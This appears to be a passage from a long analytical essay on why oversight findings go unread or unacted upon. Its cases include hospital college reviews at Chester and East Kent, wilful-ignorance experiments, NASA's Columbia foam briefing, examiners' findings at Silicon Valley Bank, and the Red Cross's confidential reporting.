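In this case the finding reached a recipient who could act on it, and the reviewers noticed the slow response and considered going to an outside authority. But the trust and the reviewers could each regard disclosure as the other's job. The CQC's chief inspector of hospitals said that both trusts and professional bodies were responsible for sharing serious safety issues. If each can reasonably expect the other to report a problem, shared responsibility is weak unless someone sets a date by which one of them must do so.

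East Kent, in south-east England, had two such reports. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health found that general paediatric doctors were staffing the neonatal intensive care unit in place of specialists, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of The Independent's article. The trust did not publish the report until the terms of reference for an independent inquiry had mentioned it. Three years after the report, the trust's children's services were rated inadequate. A 2016 review by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists raised concerns that the trust did not act on, and the same concerns featured in the avoidable death of a baby, Harry Richford, in 2017.

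At East Kent, unlike at Chester, outside experts described real weaknesses in time for the trust to correct them. Publishing their report would have let parents, staff and the regulator ask why it hadn't, though the trust might still not have acted.

### The case for keeping reviews private

Hospitals can usually choose whether to invite a college to review them. If managers knew that any criticism would appear in the local newspaper, they might not ask for a review, and the problems it would have found might stay hidden. Staff might also tell reviewers less about their own or their colleagues' mistakes. The Royal College of Physicians' *Learning from invited reviews* (2022) describes the service as support for struggling individuals and teams, who may not seek such help in public. It is a partial substitute for publishing individual reports, since it passes on general lessons from reviews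 between 2014 and 2021.

Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital (2020) refused to release its only review of the period because it covered one person's practice and would probably have identified the people involved. Kirkup accepts that trusts may need to redact some detail to protect individuals, but he sees no justification for withholding reports entirely.

An external assessment of the RCPCH's invited review service, now in evidence at the Thirlwall Inquiry, called confidentiality a "key value" of the reviews but one that was difficult to balance with transparency. Many members of the public and health professionals thought the college should reconsider keeping findings within the service.

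The inquiries offer only a partial test of the argument about candour. At Chester, the consultants Stephen Brearey and Ravi Jayaram spoke to the reviewers on the first morning. According to the notes, they said that Letby's presence on shift was the only consistent factor. Confidentiality may have made this easier to say, but they had already raised their suspicions with managers. The managers had far more to gain from secrecy and, according to Eardley, played the matter down even in private. Nurses or junior doctors with less standing might well have kept quiet if they had expected to see their words in print. A published summary that names nobody would ease some of that fear, though in a small unit colleagues can often guess who said what.

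The argument that publication would lead to fewer reviews is stronger for Liverpool than for Chester. Without the physicians' review, the vasculitis patients might have had no audit at all, even a slow one. At Chester, the college says the review should never have taken place, and a hospital too nervous to commission it might have called the police sooner. No one knows how many reviews would be lost if publication were certain. The colleges carried out about 260 in five years despite the national expectation of openness, but trusts so rarely complied that managers had little reason to fear publication. Trials that compare private with public reports are a better guide than these counts.

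The defence is also mainly about the public, and gives a hospital no good reason to withhold a safety finding from its own directors. The regulator is a harder case, because a manager who fears a CQC inspection more than a newspaper story might decline to invite reviewers. Still, the CQC already expects to hear of serious safety issues, so a hospital that stays silent is relying on the rule not being enforced. Kirkup told the BBC that Parliament might have to require trusts by law to disclose.

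Lady Justice Thirlwall proposed ways for boards to learn of trouble without waiting for managers to commission a review. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends that every hospital with a neonatal unit name someone to review its data on a national monitoring system and report to the board at least every six months. Data that called for immediate action would go to the medical director and the board at once. Managers who heard a suspicion of deliberate harm, raised in good faith, would have to act on it immediately, whether or not they believed it. These measures would have addressed much of what went wrong at Chester, if hospitals had followed them. Thirlwall also reviewed three decades of recommendations from earlier NHS inquiries. According to Mondaq, she found that the health service had not carried out most of them and had no effective way of tracking which ones it had carried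 out.

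## Why do delivered reports go unread, or reach the top in a milder form?

The directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital received their reviewers' report late and with a reassuring summary. Reports are sometimes covered up, but they can also lose their effect when nobody sets out to hide them. Readers may be short of time, or may have ordered the report mainly to show that they were being careful. Some would be better off not knowing what it contains, and the staff who brief them may make bad news sound better than it is. It is hard to say how much each of these causes matters, because most of the research concerns public reports or laboratory games.

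### How many people read reports

The World Bank publishes several hundred policy reports a year. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted downloads of 1,611 of them from the Bank's website between fiscal years 2008 and 2012. Nobody downloaded 517 of the reports (32%). Almost 40% had between 1 and 100 downloads, and only 25 reports had more than 1,000. The newest reports' short time online explains only part of this result, since 29% of the reports from 2008 also had no downloads.

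The staff who led the work rated it more highly, judging on the Bank's internal forms that 46% of the reports meant to inform public debate had fully met that aim. They may sometimes have been right, because people can read a report without downloading it. According to a World Bank blog post about the study, the team behind one well-read report printed thousands of copies and placed them in libraries. The Bank also never intended several of the reports for a wide audience, according to the post. Some dealt with narrow technical questions, and a finance ministry that had asked for advice on one could have received it directly.

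The Bank also asked the officials who had received its advice whether the work had led to a change in policy, regulations or institutions. They said it had for 77% of the projects with an answer. If that is accurate, a report with almost no public readers can still lead to change. However, the Bank had answers for only 113 of 210 projects, and the staff who led each project could choose whom to ask. Officials are also unlikely to tell a lender that they ignored its advice.

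The UN's *Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) reports that the UN secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and that nearly 65% of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads. The most popular 5% had at least 5,500. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told member states that one report in five had fewer than 1,000, and added that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading", as quoted in NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read*. The one-in-five figure is somewhat uncertain, because a drafting note in an early text of the review puts the share at 10%.

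Two thousand downloads is a small number for a public UN document, but it is about ten for each of the UN's 193 member states, and those could include every diplomat who had to vote on the subject. The review itself says that download figures alone do not prove whether a report was useful.

This limits what we can learn from the two counts about confidential reports. A prison inspector's report may need only one reader, if it is the right one, and a download count can't show who that reader was. The counts do show that large, well-funded institutions keep producing reports that few people look for. A named recipient has more reason to read a report than a website visitor does, but may also have more reason to avoid it if it is about him.

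### Too much to read

The UN secretariat publishes nearly 20% more reports than in 1990, and their average length has grown by 40% since 2005. Reports to the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council now average about 11,300 words, a third more than the UN's recommended limit. At 250 words a minute, one such report takes 45 minutes to read, and 1,100 of them would take a person about 20 weeks of full-time work. Officials are not required to read all of them and must decide which to skip.

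The UN review suggests that reports go unread "perhaps partly because of" the volume, but it did not compare busy readers with less busy ones, or long reports with short ones. According to the World Bank's figures, people downloaded its more expensive and complex reports more often than its simpler ones, so difficulty alone does not seem to drive readers away. They also downloaded reports on populous middle-income countries relatively often, which suggests that people will read a difficult document if they care about the subject.

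The best evidence on monitoring reports comes from the Federal Reserve, which admitted that bank boards with long lists of uncorrected matters were being distracted from other work. The Federal Reserve had direct experience of such reports and little reason to exaggerate a problem with its own practice. But it did not time directors as they read or test what they remembered.

Overload probably affects senior people most. The governor of one prison may receive two or three inspection reports a year, while a minister responsible for a hundred prisons could receive several a week. Repetition makes the problem worse. More than 60% of the UN's reports cover recurring topics, and inspectors who return to the same place every year often find the same faults. A reader who has seen overcrowding described in four annual reports has good reason to skim the fifth, and may miss its first mention of guards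 beating prisoners.

Lack of time is also the most acceptable excuse for not reading a report. Donald Rumsfeld gave it for not having read the ICRC's Guantánamo report. He may have been too busy, but an official who preferred not to read the report would probably have said the same thing.

### Reports as proof of diligence

A company may pay for a safety audit, mention it in its annual report and file it without reading it. The audit then can't improve the company's decisions, but the company may have ordered it only to be able to tell a regulator, a court or a journalist that independent experts had examined its operations.

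Martha Feldman and James March observed in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that organisations "gather more information than they use, yet continue to ask for more". If people collected information only to help them choose, they would stop when the next report cost more than it was worth. One explanation they offered is that the person who asks for a report often does not bear the cost of producing it. Another is that managers order too many reports because they expect more blame for missing a warning than for ordering a useless one.

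Their best-known explanation is that, in a society that admires rational decisions, a manager who gathers a lot of information looks competent, whatever he then does with it. The management blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises this as the volume of information becoming a measure of the decision-maker's competence.

A manager who wants a report for this purpose gets most of the benefit from commissioning it and the rest from receiving it, so he gains nothing by reading it. He would care much more about the reviewers' reputation and the date of their visit than about what they found. The Chester review only partly fits this description, since the medical director may also have wanted a real answer.

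Even in a well-run organisation, most reports will lead to no decision, because the organisation can't tell in advance which inspections will find something serious and so collects reports from all of them. To show that reports served only as symbols, a researcher would have to find that serious findings were treated the same as trivial ones.

Feldman and March interpreted earlier research on organisations in general. They did not count how many reports were symbolic or study inspectors in particular. The idea that organisations order some reports for show is plausible but difficult to test from outside, because an organisation that wanted a report for show and one that was merely careless would leave similar records. Reports ordered for show can also prove useful unintentionally, because they stay in the files, where a new manager or a public inquiry may read them properly.

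### The advantage of not knowing

People who haven't learned of a harm can keep causing it with an easier conscience. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this using two versions of a game with small sums of money. Each participant chose between options A and B, which set payments for the participant and an anonymous stranger.

| Option | Participant receives | Stranger receives in version 1 | Stranger receives in version 2 |
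|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Of the participants who played version 1 and saw all the payments, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would receive four dollars more. Other participants saw only their own payments. They knew that the two versions were equally likely and that they could click a button for free to find out which one they were playing. Anyone who wanted to be fair had good reason to click, because in version 2 option A was better for both people.

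In this second group, 44% did not click, and most of them (86%) took the extra dollar. Among all participants in this group who were playing version 1, 37% chose the fair option, half the share when everyone could see the payments. Most participants who clicked and discovered a conflict chose fairly, and only 25% chose A. Many people who would probably have been fair if they had known the facts therefore chose not to find out when they could do so for free.

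Participants may have left the button alone because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people often do whatever requires no action. To rule this out, Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not. Participants had to open one of them, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and fair choices in version 1 fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made no decisions that counted, so these percentages are based on very few people.

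Later work suggests that the effect is real but smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that about 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received the information, compared with a drop of 37 points in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) gives avoidance rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies and lists other studies that found no effect, including some in Norway.

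Some participants who stayed ignorant were not looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua think inattention may explain a sizeable part of the behaviour. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, suggests that some participants may sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences. A manager may likewise believe that "we didn't know" is a complete defence, and feel no need to find out. Spiekermann adds that a convenient belief is much easier to keep when everyone around you shares it, which would apply to a management team that agreed not to worry about an inspection.

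None of these experiments used inspection reports. The participants gave up a dollar at most and would never meet the stranger, while a hospital manager has patients, professional duties and a career to consider. Her duties should make her more willing to read a report, but she also has far more than a dollar to lose if what she learns means closing a ward. The experiments show that people can have a motive to avoid information even when very little is at stake, but they don't measure how often that motive determines what a manager reads.

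It is also harder to stay ignorant of a delivered report than it was to stay ignorant in the experiment, because the information has already arrived. The closest a recipient can come is to leave the annex unopened, ask for a short oral briefing, or put off a follow-up visit. Defaults made a large difference in one study that Grossman and Hua reviewed. Fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when it appeared unless they declined it. By analogy, a serious finding in the first paragraph of a covering letter should be harder to avoid than the same finding in an appendix.

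Legal liability can produce the same motive. Courts and regulators often treat someone who knew of a danger more harshly than someone who did not, and a dated report is good evidence of what its recipient knew. If an inspector reports that the wiring in the east wing could start a fire, and a manager reads this and does nothing, he is in a worse position after a fire than if he could say he never received the report. His lawyers may therefore prefer to hear about such dangers by telephone, which usually leaves no written record.

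The law sets some limits on this. In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, but only when a person believes a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An official who lets a report sink to the bottom of a pile has probably done neither. Company directors can less easily plead ignorance, because they have a legal duty to keep themselves informed. This whole argument rests on incentives, so it explains why someone might leave a report unread but doesn't show how many people do.

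### Bad news on the way up

Senior people are seldom the first to read a report. A subordinate summarizes it for them or answers it on their behalf, as staff lawyers seem to have done with the ICRC's November 2003 paper on Abu Ghraib. This saves time, but they then depend on the subordinate's willingness to pass on unpleasant findings.

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied people's willingness to pass on bad news in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Students who had come to take part in a study learned of a telephone message for another participant, who had not yet arrived. The message was to call home at once for news, which was either good or bad. When he arrived, students were more likely to give him the whole message if they knew the news was good. If they knew it was bad, they more often told him only to call home. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM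 effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

The students had not caused the bad news and had nothing to lose by mentioning it, so their reluctance seems to have come only from awkwardness. An employee who tells a director about a failure in the director's own department risks much more. But unlike the students, the employee has a duty to pass on bad news, so it isn't clear that the effect would be stronger at work.

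The students delivered part of the message. The other participant knew that he had to call home, so he had no reason to suspect that the messenger was holding anything back. A director who hears that "the inspectors raised some points about staffing" is in the same position. He knows there is a report and roughly what it is about, and may feel no need to ask for the text.

The MUM experiment was about family news, not inspection, so applying its results here requires a large extrapolation. Internal auditors are a closer case, because they work inside an organisation, examine its controls and report problems to senior management and the board. In a survey published in 2015 by the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, chief internal auditors said they had been told to omit or change important findings.

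This is direct evidence about people whose job is to monitor. The auditors were ready to report a problem, but someone with power over them wanted it removed, which is different from embarrassment. However, the auditors were describing their own treatment, and nobody could check their accounts against the original drafts. Those with a grievance may also have been more willing to answer. And being told to change a finding doesn't prove that the auditor changed it.

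Outside inspectors do not usually depend on the examined organisation for their salaries, so its managers can't simply give them orders. But once a report has arrived, managers can write a gentler summary for the board to read instead, without changing the report itself.

### What NASA's engineers knew about the foam

A summary can also lose the main point even when its writers are trying to be accurate. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. A team of engineers estimated the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and on 24 January they presented their results with slides prepared by Boeing. On 1 February, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

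The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, reproduced one of the slides with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information. The engineers had used a model based on tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches to predict how deeply the foam might have cut into the wing's protective tiles. The slide listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as large, though later analysis reduced this to about 400 times. The model was therefore a poor guide to what had happened, and the engineers had good reason to be unsure of their conclusion.

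| What the engineers knew | What a reader could find on the slide |
|---|---|
| The foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces | Two volumes in the bottom line, with no ratio |
| The tests could say little about a piece of this size | "Significantly outside of test database", close to the bottom |
| Foam that broke through a tile's coating could do serious harm | "Significant" damage, the same word that the slide used for minor technical points |
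| They had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit and had none | Nothing |

The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A conservative engineering model errs towards predicting too much damage. The title referred to how the model had performed in the tests, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the wing was probably safe. The comparison of volumes came only after several levels of indented points. Tufte suggested that an accurate title would have said that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant.

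The Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager might read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation". The most senior managers had even less to go on, because the slides went to an intermediate group of engineers and managers, whose head gave a spoken summary to the team in charge of the mission. The Board found that neither group had heard a full account of the assumptions behind the analysis or how uncertain they were. Each step probably seemed reasonable to the person who took it, since an engineer has to choose what goes on a slide, and a manager with a few minutes to speak will give the conclusion before the doubts.

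There is better evidence that the warning grew weaker than that a stronger one would have saved the crew. The foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material from the tiles, so even a perfect slide about tiles would not have described the fatal damage. Foam had also struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. They had dropped the engineers' request for pictures before the briefing. Tufte and the Board knew how the flight had ended when they read the slide, so the line at the bottom must have looked far more important to them than it did to the audience on 24 January.

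People who worked for NASA or its contractors wrote the briefing, so it differs from an outside inspector's report to an organisation that may resent it. If anything, NASA's managers had a stronger interest in hearing the truth than such an organisation would. The briefing is still one of the best-documented cases of a finding that became milder as it was passed up to managers, because the Board obtained the slides and could compare them with what the engineers had known.

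## Why are findings that have been read still not acted on?

When Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its examiners, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. The bank's managers knew about these findings. They had written plans in reply, hired new risk officers and rebuilt a test that examiners had criticised, but they had not corrected the weaknesses that brought the bank down.

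Outsiders can follow what happened because the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published letters that it normally keeps secret. The staff who wrote the review had not supervised the bank, but they were still judging their own institution. They finished in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight. Michael Barr, the vice chair who requested the review, also had an interest in its conclusion that policies begun before he took office were partly to blame.

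### What stands behind an examiner's finding

Examiners can mark a matter requiring attention as urgent, but the bank has to fix the problem, because supervisors don't run banks. If it doesn't, they can lower its ratings. The Federal Reserve rates a large bank's holding company on each of capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A "Deficient-1", the second-lowest grade, in even one of these areas creates a presumption that supervisors will follow up with a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement that sets out fixes and deadlines. Regulators also have formal enforcement powers against unsafe practices. None of these sanctions is automatic, so the pressure on a bank to act on a finding depends on how willing supervisors are to use them.

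### What examiners told Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. This created liquidity risk, the danger that a bank can't find enough cash to pay its depositors. The bonds carried interest-rate risk, because bonds lose value when rates rise. The two risks made each other worse, since a bank that has to sell bonds to repay depositors turns a paper loss into a real one.

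The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* summarises six findings on liquidity that examiners issued in November 2021, two of them urgent. Examiners found that the bank tested itself against a slow-moving crisis, though a real one might be immediate. It based its assumptions about deposits on banks that were not comparable, and its emergency plan relied on unrealistic amounts of funding from sources it had not tested properly. In May 2022 examiners added three urgent findings, on the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit. They issued the only finding on interest-rate risk in November 2022. The bank's model had predicted that income would rise with interest rates, but income had fallen.

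| Date | Information | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity | The chief executive |
| 23 May 2022 | Findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | The board and internal audit; management four days later |
| 21 July 2022 | Lower ratings | The board |
| 8–9 November 2022 | Management's first substantial account of deposit losses and the risks for 2023 | The board |
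| 15 November 2022 | The finding on interest-rate risk | The chief executive |
| 1 December 2022 | A memo naming liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession | Senior Federal Reserve officials |
| 14 February 2023 | A briefing that used the bank as an example of financial risk | The Federal Reserve's own Board of Governors |

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco addressed both letters about the two fatal risks to Greg Becker, the chief executive, through his regulatory affairs staff (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2021; *2022 CAMELS Exam*, 2022). It addressed an August 2021 letter about lending to the board of directors instead. The May 2022 letter, which California DFPI (2022), the state's bank regulator, also published, records that examiners discussed its findings with the board before they discussed them with management.

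The address on a letter doesn't show who read it, and directors may have received copies of the other two. But management did not properly highlight the liquidity problem in its updates to the full board until a year after the first letter. The bank had also exceeded its limit for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee heard about these breaches, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. Poor information may explain why many directors did not act, but it doesn't explain the conduct of the managers, who had the letters.

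### Changing the model

Managers did respond to the liquidity findings by building a new stress test, a calculation of whether the bank could pay its depositors through a crisis. The test showed that the bank would run out of money. At the end of August 2022, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days. A month later, it was about $23 billion short of what it would need to survive 90 days.

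The managers then borrowed more and began arranging further emergency funding, but had not finished arranging it by the following March. In October they also changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the amount the bank appeared to need over 30 days by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why. Examiners had criticised the old assumptions, so some revision was to be expected, but the new ones were much less cautious, and the managers adopted them when the bank was failing the test badly.

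Managers handled interest-rate risk in a similar way. In April 2022, with the bank over its limit, they began assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk but not the real risk. Between March and July they also removed hedges, financial contracts that would have protected the bank's income if rates rose, because they were more worried that rates would fall.

A finding that criticises a bank's measurement can lead managers to improve it or just to make its result look better. Both look like progress from outside, so an examiner has to check whether the bank now holds more cash or fewer risky bonds.

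### Pay, and a board that did not press

Silicon Valley Bank's senior managers had little to gain personally from correcting a finding. Their 2021 bonuses depended on the bank's return on equity and total shareholder return. The chief executive and chief financial officer had not met their objective of building a risk programme fit for a large bank, but this did not reduce their awards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. A week before it failed, the bank described risk management as a "key component of compensation decisions", but the specific measures it listed all concerned returns and the share price, according to Bank Director's *What Silicon Valley Bank's Failure Means for Incentive Compensation*.

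The directors who set pay knew that the risk programme was weak, but they did not change bonuses because they feared losing executives, who already earned less than their counterparts at similar banks. The May 2022 findings required the board to hold managers accountable for risk. The board submitted a plan to do so in August, but the bank was still redesigning its bonuses when it failed, and it paid cash bonuses for 2022 that same day.

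Bonuses gave managers a motive to favour short-term profit, but that doesn't prove that pay drove any particular decision. Until the autumn of 2022, managers also believed that higher interest rates would raise the bank's income, because their model predicted it. Someone with no bonus at stake might have made the same mistake, but would perhaps have questioned the model sooner.

The board could have corrected for the managers' incentives by demanding to see results, but the Federal Reserve found that the board often treated findings as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. This is often true of fast-growing companies, but it is also a reason to slow growth, and the bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021.

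### Why supervisors waited

In late 2021 the examiners considered rating the bank's governance "Deficient-1". Colleagues in San Francisco and Washington decided there was not yet enough evidence, partly because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Washington let the examiners postpone the ratings, and the downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, which several offices had to review, and considered waiting for the results of further examinations. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed. The two delays together took up nearly all of the 16 months between the liquidity letter and the failure.

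Sending the memorandum sooner might not have been enough. The draft, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, would have given the board 90 days to submit a plan for overseeing management better. If supervisors had sent it a month after the downgrade, the plan would have been due in mid-December, less than three months before depositors fled.

In interviews, staff said that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required either. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum about its technology, but dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not support it. The reviewers could not determine how much this pressure contributed, and the staff who described it had reason to blame something other than their own judgement.

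Supervisors' decision to accept the bank's explanation for a shortfall in easily sold assets is hard to justify, even without hindsight. From July 2022, a regulation required the bank to hold enough of these assets to pass its own 30-day test, and it did not. Managers described the gap as "operational", meaning that the bank owned suitable assets but lacked the arrangements to turn them into cash quickly. The reviewers concluded that the gap was an apparent violation that justified an urgent finding. Supervisors could have cited it without predicting a bank run.

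Officials above the examiners also received warnings. The December memo reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during 2022. The February briefing warned that banks with large unrealised losses faced "significant safety and soundness risks", but the next steps it listed were to train staff and raise awareness in the industry. Becker had been a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco since 2019. The reviewers found no unethical behaviour by supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* does not list his role among its four causes.

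After the 2008 financial crisis, two reviews of the Federal Reserve's supervision reported that examiners who found faults did not always demand quick correction, and that a culture of consensus caused delay. According to the Federal Reserve, these reviews changed how it supervised the very largest banks, but they circulated mostly inside the organisation and were never formally completed. In 2011 its inspector general examined 35 failures of smaller banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. Because the study covered only failed banks, it can't show how often a finding leads a bank to correct a problem and survive.

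### One finding in 31 was about interest rates

Thirteen of the 31 open findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Six concerned liquidity, and one concerned interest-rate risk. Examiners had marked 12 as urgent, including findings on vendor management and the inventory of computer equipment, but not the interest-rate finding.

A label that applies to two findings in five gives managers little help in deciding what to do first. It also rates each finding separately, although the greatest danger to this bank came from two findings together. Its deposits were unreliable and its bonds had lost value, and each problem made the other more dangerous.

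The wording of the findings made them even harder to rank. The liquidity examination considered the bank's practices separately from the amount of cash and bonds it held. In August 2022 supervisors still thought the bank had a sufficient buffer, though the ratings letter (Federal Reserve, 2023) warned that weak practices could threaten its safety if it did not fix them in time. A manager could reasonably conclude that the bank was sound but its methods needed work. The reviewers later concluded that the bank had treated some serious risks as "a process to fix", but supervisors had encouraged this by describing those risks as process problems.

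Examiners had noticed weaknesses in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they raised them orally or as written advice, neither of which counts as a finding. Because the bank's rating in this area remained satisfactory, supervisors planned less work on it, which made them less likely to find reasons to lower the rating. They postponed a full examination to the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first.

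### What a count of corrected findings can hide

Auditors often judge their influence by the share of their recommendations that organisations carry out. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to Silicon Valley Bank since 2019, and 31 findings were open, all issued in that period. If both figures cover the same kinds of finding, the bank had closed 23, or 43%. But 16 of the open findings were less than a year old, and some would take a long time to fix. Leaving out everything issued in the final year could raise the rate to as much as 61%. Some auditors therefore wait a fixed period before counting. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, waits four years.

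Easy repairs tend to come first, and a fixed period doesn't solve that problem. If Silicon Valley Bank had corrected every finding except the seven on liquidity and interest rates, it would have closed 77% of its open findings. A better board and risk programme might have helped it indirectly, but the bank could have made all those corrections while still holding the same bonds and deposits.

The number of open findings also depends on how examiners record them. In December 2022 the Federal Reserve (2022) reported material weaknesses in the bank's internal audit, including in how auditors assessed risk and carried out their work. Examiners told the bank to address these weaknesses in its reply to the urgent finding from May, rather than issuing a new finding. This sensibly avoided duplication, but it left the count unchanged even though examiners had identified more faults.

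The number of outstanding findings can also fall without any repairs. The FDIC, another US bank regulator, is abolishing two older categories of finding. It will review the outstanding findings in those categories and either reclassify them as matters requiring attention or close them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. Many may deserve to be closed, but a researcher who compared the totals before and after would see an apparent improvement that did not come from banks fixing problems.

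### Did examiners look at the wrong things?

A witness before Congress interpreted the failure differently, arguing in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable powers and should have directed them at the core financial risks that destroyed the bank. On this view, tougher enforcement would mainly have made managers work faster on less important problems. Banks and their trade groups had complained for years that examiners issued too many findings with no clear link to financial risk, according to *Regulators Raise the Bar*, by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine. Banks would benefit from receiving fewer findings, but those issued to Silicon Valley Bank give their complaint some support.

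The witness's argument fits interest-rate risk well, because supervisors had the evidence for years and spent their time elsewhere. It fits liquidity poorly, because the 2021 findings identified the right weakness 16 months before the failure and supervisors did not insist on a quick fix. Even a quick fix would probably not have saved the bank. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought better emergency funding would have made the collapse more orderly but would not have prevented it. An early, forceful finding about the bonds might have done more, but examiners never issued one.

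Regulators have since moved towards the witness's view. The rule that the OCC and the FDIC completed in August 2026 ties matters requiring attention more closely to material financial harm. It also defines an unsafe or unsound practice, the usual ground for formal enforcement. Such a practice must depart from prudent standards and either have caused material financial harm or be likely to if it continues, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

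Under such standards, examiners in 2021 would have had to justify many of the technology findings more carefully, and might have had more time to examine the bonds. But they might have struggled to issue the liquidity findings, since they believed the bank had enough cash and were criticising only its methods. They could still have cited the failed 30-day test in July 2022, because it broke a regulation, but the bank collapsed less than eight months later.

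The requirement to tie each criticism to objective facts should make the remaining findings harder for a board to dismiss. It could also bring back the delay that Federal Reserve staff described, when they kept collecting evidence while the bank grew weaker.

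## Does confidentiality make a report more or less likely to be acted on?

Confidentiality keeps a finding from outsiders who could press for a repair, as well as from those who could do damage with it. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, for example, did not see the examiners' letters until the bank had failed. If they had read in 2021 that the bank's emergency plan was weak, they might have pressed its managers to find more cash, or they might have withdrawn their money and caused the collapse sooner.

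A study of hospitals in Wisconsin comes closest to directly testing which effect is larger. Its results favour publication, but the ratings came from state records, so hospitals could not avoid being rated by refusing to cooperate. Prison services and companies, however, can often deny monitors access.

### Why the Red Cross reports in private

After the Wall Street Journal published the leaked report on Iraq in May 2004, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, defended private approaches to governments. He said they allowed the organisation "to act in a decisive manner" and kept its access to detainees. In 2003 ICRC delegates visited 469,648 detainees in 1,923 places of detention in about 80 countries. Delegates usually have to negotiate access, and publicity could make that harder.

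*Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event* (2005), the ICRC's guidelines on how it responds to violations of the laws of war, argues that confidentiality allows candid talks aimed at solutions and avoids the politics of a public debate. A minister may be able to admit a fault in a private meeting that they would have to deny in parliament.

Antonella Notari, the ICRC's chief spokeswoman, noted in an Associated Press interview carried by Fox News (2015) that public criticism had not halted atrocities in the Balkan wars or prevented the genocide in Rwanda. These cases show that publicity can fail, but not that private talks would have done better.

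She also mentioned Souha Bechara, who spent ten years in a prison camp in southern Lebanon. For the first six, Bechara had a bucket for a toilet and no contact with her family. Then the ICRC gained access through confidential talks with Israel, paid for improvements and put the women back in touch with their families. Bechara's account is good evidence that access helps detainees, but weaker evidence on whether officials act on private reports, because the delegates did much of the work themselves.

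### The case against

An official who ignores a private report runs little risk, because the only outsiders who know about it have promised to keep quiet. Hospital managers in Britain were in this position when they did not publish their royal college reviews. According to Fox News, the ICRC kept its February 2004 report on Iraq confidential because it saw American officials making progress. Until the report leaked, no outsider could check that judgement.

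Confidentiality also hides successes. If a prison governor stops a beating after monitors raise it privately, no newspaper reports it. Public failures usually come to light through a leak or an inquiry after a disaster, while known successes come mostly from the monitoring bodies' own accounts. Neither is a fair sample, so the known cases can't show how often private reporting works.

### The Wisconsin hospital study

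In the autumn of 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that bought health care together around Madison, Wisconsin, published a report rating 24 hospitals. It showed whether each had more or fewer deaths and complications than expected in areas such as surgery, heart care and maternity care, and it listed the best hospitals at the top. The Alliance had the report inserted in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their employees' homes.

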